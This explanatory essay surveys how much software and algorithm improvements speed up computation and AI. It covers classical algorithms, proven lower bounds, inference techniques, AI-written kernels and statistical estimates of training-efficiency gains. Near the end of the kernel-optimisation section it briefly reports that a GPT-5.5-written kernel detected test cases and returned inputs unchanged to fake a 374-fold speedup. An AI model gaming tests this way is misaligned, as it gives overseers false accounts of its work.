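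She warns that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly, and her data on satisfiability solvers show how much this can matter. These programs look for a way to make a long logical formula true, or prove that none exists. In competitions held on fixed hardware between 2007 and 2011, their performance rose by 5 to 15% a year. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, had selected problems to illustrate how fast solvers had progressed. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times, although it is unclear what hardware he used. Another problem in his collection was not solved within the time limit in any year.

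In one physics example, better algorithms sped up simulations of models of magnetic materials by seven orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, while better hardware sped them up by three. The physics evidence has a similar weakness, because this example comes from a report written to win support for large simulations.

Chess offers a fairer comparison because programs from different years can be rated on equivalent machines. Ratings are in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about three-quarters of the available score. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Grace's noisy estimates suggest that hardware accounted for roughly half of this. On one list with fixed hardware, the best program of 2013, Komodo CCT, was rated 256 points above the best program of 2006, Rybka 1.1.

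Converting those 256 points into a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how much a faster computer helps. Chess programmers' rule of thumb is 60 points for each doubling of processor speed. At that rate, Rybka would have needed a machine about 19 times faster to catch up. But when a Swedish rating list changed its computers in 2008, Grace could attribute at most 30 points to the doubling of processor speed. At 30 points per doubling, the machine would have to be about 370 times faster. The software advantage is well established in this case, but its size in compute is uncertain by a factor of about 20.

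Nearly all of the improvement after 2006 also came in a single jump. The Swedish list introduced its new computers just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared, so its ratings alone would have made the new hardware seem responsible. But lists that kept the same hardware recorded a large jump at the same time.

### Proven lower bounds

A lower bound shows how much improvement remains, which past gains do not. It is a proof that no algorithm of a specified kind can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of operations. Only such proofs set hard limits on gains from software alone.

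Sorting by comparison is the standard example. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>21</sup>, or 2,097,152, orders. Any method that works by comparing items therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. For n items, the minimum grows in proportion to n log n, and good sorting methods already achieve that growth rate.

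The theorem covers only algorithms "of a specified kind", so it does not apply to counting sort, which never compares two items. Counting sort tallies how often each value occurs, and it needs only about 4n steps if there are few possible values.

A simple bound can sometimes show how much gain remains. A multigrid program uses about 60 operations per grid point, and any method has to produce a value at every point. If each value takes at least one operation, the remaining gain on Bentley's problem is at most about 60-fold, after a 280,000-fold gain so far.

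Until 2026, mathematicians did not know whether the Fourier transform of n samples could be computed in fewer than about n log n operations. Jacques Morgenstern had shown in 1973 that n log n operations are necessary if no constant in the calculation exceeds one in absolute value, but nobody could prove it without such a restriction. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs about n(log n)<sup>1−ε</sup> operations, where ε is 10<sup>−13</sup>. For a million samples, ignoring constant factors, that saves about three operations in ten trillion. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls the result amazing and of no practical value for now.

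OpenAI also found a way to multiply n-digit integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Experts widely believed this was impossible, writes Harvey (2026) in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. Harvey, who helped discover the previous record-holder, considers the advance huge in theory because earlier improvements since 1971 were far smaller for sufficiently large numbers. However, the first version reduces the work only by a factor of (log n)<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is 2<sup>−182</sup>. To halve the work, log n would need more digits than the Earth has atoms.

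Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of these October results, but expects some of the ideas to be useful once people understand them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, writes in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most of the new AI-discovered algorithms have constants so large that the algorithms make no difference at any practical input size.

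On 24 November OpenAI settled how many steps a Fourier transform needs in linear circuits, the standard theoretical model. Each step in a linear circuit multiplies two earlier values by any chosen constants and adds the results. For n samples, about n times the square root of log n steps are necessary and sufficient. When n is 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, log n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the best possible method needs about 4.5 times fewer steps than the FFT, ignoring constants. At the same size, the FFT itself improved on direct calculation by a factor of about 50,000.

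Even the remaining 4.5 may not be achievable in practice. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the model does not count memory access or the work of preparing the constants, and that OpenAI gives no explicit constants for its faster method. He expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT.

Another proof released the same day concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices with n<sup>3</sup> multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81. OpenAI proved that the lowest achievable exponent is exactly 9/4; many researchers had expected 2. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for each size: an exact method needs at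 least n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For n = 4,096, the schoolbook method uses about 69 billion multiplications and the bound is about 67 million, so no exact method can reduce the number of multiplications below the schoolbook count by more than a factor of about a thousand.

### What classical algorithms can tell us about AI

The thousandfold limit on matrix multiplication applies when a program must produce the exact product of two given matrices. A different network could be just as capable with smaller or fewer matrices, so the limit does not cap the gains for AI as a whole. No theorem gives the least computation needed for a model that is, say, equally good at mathematics, because nobody has defined that ability precisely enough to prove one.

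The same vagueness makes past gains harder to measure. OpenAI notes that efficiency is easier to track for sorting than for machine learning because the difficulty of a sorting task is clearer. Grace's figures for machine learning are mostly accuracy levels. For instance, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences went from about 90% accuracy in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008, on tests that were not strictly comparable. These percentages don't show how much less computation the later programs would have needed to match the accuracy of the earlier ones.

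Slow progress of this kind was also a poor predictor of later progress. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who observed in 2012 that language and vision software tended to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. Language models have since gone far beyond that plateau, using different methods and much more computation.

The classical record shows that better software can yield gains of many thousands of times on fixed hardware for some problems and almost none for others. It doesn't provide a typical multiplier that could be applied to AI, or show how quickly researchers would have made these discoveries if their computers had stopped improving. Like Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that good ideas may have to wait for better hardware. If he is right, even a gain measured by running an old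 and a new program on the same machine depends partly on the better hardware used to develop the new one.

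## Running a given model faster on a given chip

The speed limits for a given model on a given chip are easy to calculate, although nobody can prove how little computation an intelligent program needs. Each second, a chip can perform only so many arithmetic operations and move only so many bytes between its memory and its arithmetic units. Better code can bring a program closer to these two limits but cannot exceed them.

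### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

Whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic limits a program's speed depends on how much arithmetic the program does for each byte it moves, a ratio engineers call arithmetic intensity. If the intensity is I, the memory bandwidth is B and the peak arithmetic rate is P, the program can run no faster than the smaller of I × B and P. Memory bandwidth is therefore the bottleneck when I is below P/B, and the arithmetic units are the bottleneck when I is above it.

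*GQLA* (2026) puts the crossover between the memory-bandwidth and arithmetic limits at about 295 FLOP per byte for Nvidia's H800 chip. For the H20-3e, an export-restricted chip with about a seventh of the arithmetic rate and more bandwidth, it is about 31. The same operation can therefore be limited by memory bandwidth on one chip and by arithmetic on another, as *KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out.

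A language model does both kinds of work. It processes a prompt's tokens together, so it uses each parameter many times per fetch from memory. But it writes its answer one token at a time. For a single user, the chip has to fetch every parameter again for each token, and it does only one multiplication and one addition with each. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an intensity of one to two FLOP per byte for this stage, far below the crossover.

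Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. If it runs a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, it must read 70 gigabytes for each token, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens per second (3,350 / 70). Generating tokens at that rate takes 6.7 trillion operations per second. The chip can do about 990 trillion (its crossover of 295 FLOP per byte times 3.35 terabytes per second), so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

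### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the relevant limit that a program reaches. At the same precision and operation count, better code can speed the program up by at most the inverse of that share.

Some widely used code already has high utilisation. FlashAttention, a family of hand-written programs for the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, has a new version for each generation of chips. According to *AutoKernel* (2026), the second version reached 50 to 73% of peak arithmetic on the A100, and the third reached 85% on the H100. Perfect code could therefore run 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the second version, but only 1.18 times as fast as the third.

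Utilisation is often worse when a model writes for one user. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips and compared the results with the time needed just to read the data from memory. In the main test, the slow L4 chip reached 81% of its bandwidth limit, while the H100, which has 11 times the bandwidth, reached only 27%. One reason is that the computer's main processor has to launch many small programs for every token, and this delay doesn't shrink when memory gets faster. Recording the launches once and replaying them sped up the L4 by only 3% and the H100 by 26%, which still left the H100 at about a third of its limit.

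### Fewer bits per parameter

Developers often store parameters as 16-bit numbers. Rounding them to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, cuts the memory traffic for parameters to a quarter. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each small group of parameters shares a scaling factor that adapts those values to the group. Some recent chips also do arithmetic faster on 4-bit numbers.

*ReQAT* (2026) reports that a model with its parameters stored in fewer bits produced up to 3.13 times the output of the 16-bit version on Nvidia's B200 chip. When both versions fitted in memory and served the same number of users, the gain was 1.8 to 1.9 times, probably from faster arithmetic. The rest came from using the memory freed by the smaller parameters to serve more users.

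The saving depends heavily on the supporting code. On the L4, Chen cut the time per token from 62.3 to 17.4 milliseconds with one 4-bit package, making the model 3.6 times as fast. Two other common packages were supposed to cut memory traffic by the same factor of four, but they made the model only 1.4 and 1.05 times as fast.

Rounding can also make a model less accurate. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 4-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 82.0% on school mathematics problems, against 85.8% for the 16-bit original. On general knowledge it lost 1.3 points. Very large models tolerate the rounding fairly well, while small ones often lose noticeable accuracy, according to *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026). Developers can recover much of the loss by training the 4-bit version to imitate the original. But going from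 4 bits to one could save at most another factor of four, so this source of gains is nearly exhausted.

### Serving many users at once

The chip can use each parameter it fetches for every user who is waiting for a token. Serving users in a batch therefore raises total output without speeding up the model for any one of them. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the arithmetic units would become the bottleneck only at about 150 users, with a total output of about 7,000 tokens per second.

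The chip usually runs out of memory first. For each conversation, the model keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 70 gigabytes of parameters leave 10 for caches. If each conversation is 2,000 tokens long and each token takes up a third of a megabyte, 15 users fit. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would leave 45 gigabytes for caches, enough for 67 users.

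| Bits per parameter | Users | Data read for each step | Most tokens per second for each user | Most tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 71 GB | 47 | 47 |
| 8 | 15 | 80 GB | 42 | 630 |
| 4 | 1 | 36 GB | 94 | 94 |
| 4 | 67 | 80 GB | 42 | 2,800 |

Halving the size of the parameters doubles the speed for a single user and raises the total output of a full chip about 4.5 times. Total output rises more because the freed memory can hold caches for more conversations, while reading the full memory still takes 24 milliseconds regardless of how it is divided between parameters and caches. Longer conversations reduce the gain from batching because each one needs a larger cache, and the chip has to read every cache separately.

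### Guessing several tokens ahead

A chip with idle arithmetic units can also work on several tokens for the same user at once. Each token depends on the ones before it, so speculative decoding uses a small draft model to guess the next few tokens quickly. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, reading its parameters only once. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. The rule for accepting guesses is designed to leave the probabilities of the large model's output unchanged.

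Suppose the draft model guesses three tokens, and the large model accepts each with a probability of 0.8 if it has accepted the ones before. Each pass of the large model then yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or 2.95, tokens. Drafting time reduces this gain. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that one pass of a draft model took about 12.5% as long as a pass of a 70-billion-parameter model, and an estimated 37.5% as long as a pass of an 8-billion-parameter one. Drafting three tokens and checking them would therefore take 1.375 times as long as an ordinary step for the 70-billion-parameter model, for a speedup of about 2.1 times, and 2.125 times as long for the 8-billion-parameter model, for a speedup of about 1.4 times.

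The gains they measured are similar. On H100 chips running vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, speculative decoding made a 70-billion-parameter model 1.96 times faster for one user and 1.72 times faster with a batch of 32. For an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, the speedup fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the batch grew from 1 to 128. They estimate that an ideal combination of several ways of guessing could reach a speedup of 4.9 times. Nobody can build it yet, because it requires knowing in advance which method will guess best at each point.

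### Activating only part of the network

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the models tested in *Replay the Curvature* (2026), has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. A conventional, or dense, network of the same size would need about 23 times as much arithmetic per token. The chips still have to store all 397 billion parameters, which take up about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

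The factor of 23 overstates the gain, because a developer without this technique would probably build a smaller dense model instead. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by holding the computation per token fixed and varying the share of the network that each token used from 100% down to 0.8%. The smaller the share, the better the trained model performed for the same training compute. The advantage over dense models also grew with compute. However, a developer has to choose the design before training, so an operator can't normally use it to speed up an existing model.

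### Which gains multiply and which compete

The speedups from using fewer bits per number and from better code generally multiply, because fewer bits reduce the data the chip has to move and better code moves that data more efficiently. Using fewer bits also makes larger batches possible.

Speculative decoding and batching compete for the same idle arithmetic units. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends speculation for fast answers to a few users, batching for high total output, and never using both together. In *AgentSpec* (2026), the best guessing method made a coding agent more than 2.5 times faster for one user, but above a batch size of 32, speculation was slower than ordinary decoding. *JS²* (2026) also found that the gain shrank and then became a loss as batches grew, and that this happened at smaller batch sizes on a less powerful chip.

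Speculative decoding can still be worth combining with large batches. Liu and colleagues measured a 21% gain at a batch of 128. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model gained more from speculation in large batches than in small ones. With long conversations, reading the caches can keep the arithmetic units waiting even when the batch is large.

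Sparse models gain less than dense ones from small batches, because different users' tokens use different experts. If each token used a random 4.3% of the Qwen model's parameters, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 75% of them. The chips would read about 300 billion parameters for the batch, compared with 544 billion if they served the 32 users one at a time. That is a reduction by a factor of only 1.8, compared with 32 for a dense model. Sparse models therefore need batches of hundreds or thousands of tokens to make full use of the hardware, which favours operators with many customers.

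### Smaller models and falling prices

Distillation goes further than these methods because it replaces the model with a smaller "student" trained to imitate it. A student with 7 billion parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic and memory traffic of a 70-billion-parameter teacher. But the student may match the teacher on the tasks it trained for and do worse on others. The tenfold saving therefore counts as a software gain only on tasks where someone has checked that the student performs as well as the teacher.

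Prices reflect the combined savings from all these methods, but also cheaper chips and competition. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. For GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got much lower figures by calculating the cost of running a whole test. This matters because newer models often write long chains of reasoning, so an answer can become more expensive even as each token becomes cheaper. The researchers used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and kept only models that beat earlier ones on price or score. The cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold a year on competition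 mathematics.

To estimate how much software contributed, they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition between hosts keeps profit margins on these models low, so their prices follow costs more closely.

| Source of the yearly fall in cost | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
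| Remainder, probably mostly competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

The software figure for science has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The figure may be slightly too low, because Gundlach and colleagues treated a 30% yearly improvement in hardware as a 30% fall in costs, which is a factor of 1.43. The work they cite for that improvement describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar, so Tadepalli puts the hardware component at about 1.3. This would raise the software figure to about 3.5.

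The choice of models makes a bigger difference. When the analysis included every open-weight model instead of only the best offers, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers build many models for purposes other than scoring well on these tests at a low price. That is plausible, but it means the threefold rate describes the best available software, not typical software. That rate also includes gains from distillation, sparse designs and better training data, so an unknown and possibly small part of it comes from running the same model faster.

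Falling prices are not always evidence of technical progress, because a company can make a model much cheaper without changing its software. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026, but a token from a 2026 model is not the same product as one from 2020. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and quoted the view that prices were falling more widely because AI companies were under pressure to charge less and customers were moving to simpler models.

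Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### AI systems that optimise code

AI systems can now do much of the work of raising utilisation. They rewrite kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip, and measure whether each new version is faster. The speedup depends mostly on how good the original code was.

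In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written kernels with human-maintained libraries on Nvidia's B200. They gave Anthropic's Claude models only an operation to implement and a target of at least 1.2 times the speed of the existing version. The models had to write each kernel from scratch, without looking at the existing version, and write their own tests. On 8 of 10 operations, the resulting kernels ran at 1.14 to 2.34 times the speed of the existing versions. But on the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, one of the most carefully tuned programs in the field, the AI-written version ran at only 0.77 times the speed of the original.

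More guidance can help with these difficult cases. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people asked a coding agent short questions when it got stuck, such as whether a supposed limit came from the hardware or from its own design. With 162 human messages and about 11,500 actions of its own, the agent produced kernels that were on average 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. For the input sizes that real services use, they were 1.10 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. If attention takes up a third of a model's running time, even the larger gain speeds up the whole model by only about 12%.

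Much larger speedups come from code that was slow to begin with. In a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), each new Claude model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can. The faster version must pass the same tests of correctness as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

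If the number of operations and their precision stayed the same, a 52-fold gain would mean that the original code used less than 2% of the machine's capacity. Serious training code uses far more than that. Anthropic itself warns that the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. Comparing models with each other and with people is more informative, because they all start from the same code.

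In June 2026 Anthropic reported that earlier runs of the test had used different processors, which affected the measured times. When it repeated the test on a single type of processor, Opus 4 achieved a speedup of 3.95 times, Mythos Preview achieved 60.8 times, and the newer Mythos 5 achieved 69.6 times. In a separate task, Mythos 5 made a kernel 431 times faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup on that task with 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Four more days of work after the first would therefore make the kernel only 1.5 times faster again, as we would expect once the easy inefficiencies are gone. By September, Anthropic had stopped running these tests on its latest model because recent models had exceeded the best human results on many of them.

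Some reported speedups are wrong. Chen, Peng and colleagues cite a kernel written by GPT-5.5 that appeared to be 374 times faster than the original. It was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, but when it detected the test cases, it returned the input unchanged.

### The size of the combined gain

Better software could still make a 16-bit model serving a single user on an H100 up to about 30 times faster. Existing code reaches 27% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows, so perfect code would be 3.7 times faster. Four-bit parameters could multiply that by up to 4, and speculative decoding by about 2. The combined gain would be lower in practice, because launching programs on the chip takes just as long when the parameters are smaller.

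An operator that already serves many users has less to gain. If it uses 16-bit parameters and reaches 40% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate, perfect code would make the model at most 2.5 times faster, 4-bit parameters about 3 times and speculative decoding about 1.2 times. Multiplying these gives a factor of 9. This too is probably an overestimate, because 4-bit parameters help partly by allowing larger batches, which also raise utilisation, so some of the gain is counted twice. If the operator already uses 4-bit parameters, only about a factor of 3 remains.

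These totals are close to the speedup of ten to a hundred times associated with Kurzweil. That estimate is reasonable if it refers to running an existing model on an existing chip. AI systems that write better kernels can reach the limits sooner, but they can't raise the chip's peak rates or make text perfectly predictable. Larger gains require a different model that does the same work with fewer operations.

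## Statistical estimates from the record of published models

Researchers infer most software gains in training from existing models. They need each model's date, training compute, and capability score. They can then work out how much less compute later models needed to reach the same score.

Hernandez and Brown rebuilt popular image-recognition networks from after 2012 to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of that year. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in translation, where a 2017 network matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute. The 2017 network was a transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

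These results need little interpretation, because someone trained both networks to the same standard. Such pairs are rare among language models, since a developer who adopts a better method usually also uses more compute, to beat the old model rather than match it. Ho and colleagues therefore used statistics to estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute.

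### A scaling law with a term for time

They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The formula is

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to real models.

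To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow every year even if the real ones stay the same:

L = E + A/(N e<sup>at</sup>)<sup>α</sup> + B/(D e<sup>bt</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which developers get better at using parameters and data, respectively. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every (ln 2)/(a + b) years.

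Researchers can estimate how much extra compute lowers the loss by comparing models from the same year that used different amounts of compute, and how much newer methods lower it by comparing models from different years that used similar compute. Suppose ten times the compute lowers the loss by 10%, and a year of better methods lowers it by 5% with no extra compute. The year of better methods then lowers the loss about as much as tripling the compute would, because tripling is about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

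Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. The results came from tests on three standard collections of text, two of them taken from Wikipedia. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fitting. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

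Ho and colleagues extended such a rate over nine years and estimated that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The compute developers actually used grew about a millionfold over the same period. Later papers often give the period for the well-known 22,000 figure as 2012 to 2023, which is the span of the data.

Compounding makes the total far less certain than the yearly rate. Halving every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400 over nine years. The figure of 22,000 comes from a slightly faster rate, pooled from the ten best versions of the formula. At the ends of the confidence interval, the nine-year gain would be about 190 or about 17 million.

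The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation that nobody has observed directly. Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they warn against relying on the extrapolation. To check it, someone would have needed to train a model with 2014 methods and an enormous amount of compute, which no developer had any reason to do.

### Estimates from newer models

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve science problems. Tests of those abilities can track progress for only a year or two before models reach nearly full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. The score is 50% when the two are equal and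 follows an S-shaped curve on either side. Because many models took several of the same tests, the method can link an easy test from 2019 to a hard one from 2025. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from families of models that one developer built at several sizes with the same methods, so better methods could not distort it. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, a year of better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

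Only three model families had enough data to estimate the slope, k. All three are versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Because k is in the exponent, small differences between families have a large effect. The Llama 2 slope (0.20) gives a yearly gain of 4 times, while the Llama 3.1 slope (0.12) gives 20 times. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1 and 50 times. Estimating k from all the models together gives 2.7 times a year, but this probably understates progress, because the larger models were also newer and used better methods.

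Measuring how quickly developers catch up with an existing model gives much higher figures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) tracks the fall between 2023 and 2025 in the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward scores with better data was about 60-fold. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

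Outliers can easily distort this method. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute. Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its ability; as Scher acknowledges, algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. Leaving out both Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, another model that a critic suspected of distorting the trend, lowers the weighted average to about 44, so the two do not explain most of the result.

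Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer matching an existing model knows that it can be done and can often train on that model's outputs. The catch-up rate is therefore a good guide to how fast an ability will spread to developers with less compute, but not to how fast the best models would improve on fixed hardware.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separated the improvements that developers share from those that particular companies keep. It analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. The least compute needed to reach a low score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers,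 and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

They attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to the amount of compute used, and calculate that the best model at the end of the period they studied used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. But their best early model is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Compute at the real frontier therefore grew by less than they calculate.

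Anson Ho, who led both of the studies cited here under his name, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. He put software progress at about 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says this estimate might change from one day to the next. One reason it exceeds the older figure of 3 is that most of the data cover only pre-training, and early reasoning models amounted to roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

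| Study | Models covered | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pre-training | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 across three model families |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025, shared progress only | about 3.5 | not given as a yearly rate |
| Scher | 2023–2025, catching up | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI | judgement based on earlier studies | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

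Other figures in circulation add little independent evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, taken from a 2024 study. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025 but gave no published data that others could check. In October 2026, Tadepalli still found that estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

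A gain of several times per year seems likely, since quite different methods give estimates of that size. The evidence does not justify choosing 3 times per year over 10, and over five years those rates compound to total gains of about 240 times and 100,000 times.

### Better methods and more compute arrived together

The effects of better methods and more compute are hard to separate in all of these studies. If every new model had both, many different ways of dividing the improvement between them would fit the data equally well. In the invented example above, a year of progress was worth three times the compute because a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10%. If the tenfold increase lowered the loss by 20% instead, the same year would be worth only 1.7 times the compute.

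*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives a reason the 2024 study may have got this split wrong. The study's formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good, but some have better methods, and developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with weaker methods buy extra compute to keep up, the formula will underestimate how much compute helps and overestimate how fast algorithms improve. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the errors will be in the opposite direction.

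Whitfill thinks either is possible, but he points to one sign that the estimate is too high. In experiments that hold the method fixed, β, the exponent for training data, is about 0.37, but the 2024 study found about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress in using data involves dividing by β, so the true rate could be about one-ninth of the estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of about an order of magnitude, which is easy to misread because the correction divides the yearly growth rate, not the total gain. Applied to the whole estimate, dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to its ninth root, which is about 3-fold, or only 13% a year. Dividing the total gain by nine would instead leave it at about 2,400-fold.

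That is too low to believe. Hernandez and Brown measured a 61-fold gain in translation between 2014 and 2017 without a statistical split. Whitfill calls his figure a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One may be that Ho and colleagues left E out of most versions of their formula because they could not estimate it well. A real loss curve flattens as it approaches E, so a formula without E underestimates the effects of both extra compute and the passage of time. These errors tend to cancel when one effect is divided by the other, so a low β does not by itself show that progress was slow.

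The general objection remains serious. Whitfill simulated data in which methods improved by 45% a year, then applied a simplified version of the 2024 analysis. The analysis gave 93% a year when developers with better methods tended to use less data, and 16.5% when they tended to use more. These numbers depend on how much developers differ, and Mertens and colleagues have since found that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within a single company, models near the top of the efficiency range are 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. If efficiency triples each year, a 41-fold difference equals more than three years of progress.

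### Reference models, data and tests

The measured gain also depends on which method is the reference. If a new method's advantage over an old one grows with scale, a field that adopted it and then spent ten years scaling it up would seem to make steady software progress relative to the old method, even though nobody had invented anything new. Progress over those ten years would be zero if measured against the new method. Gundlach and colleagues argue from experiments that much of the 22,000-fold gain arose in this way.

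Better training data accounts for another part of the estimated gains. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks much of the gap comes from better data, including text that developers have filtered carefully or generated with other models. When a stronger model generates the data, the studies usually leave out the compute used to train that model.

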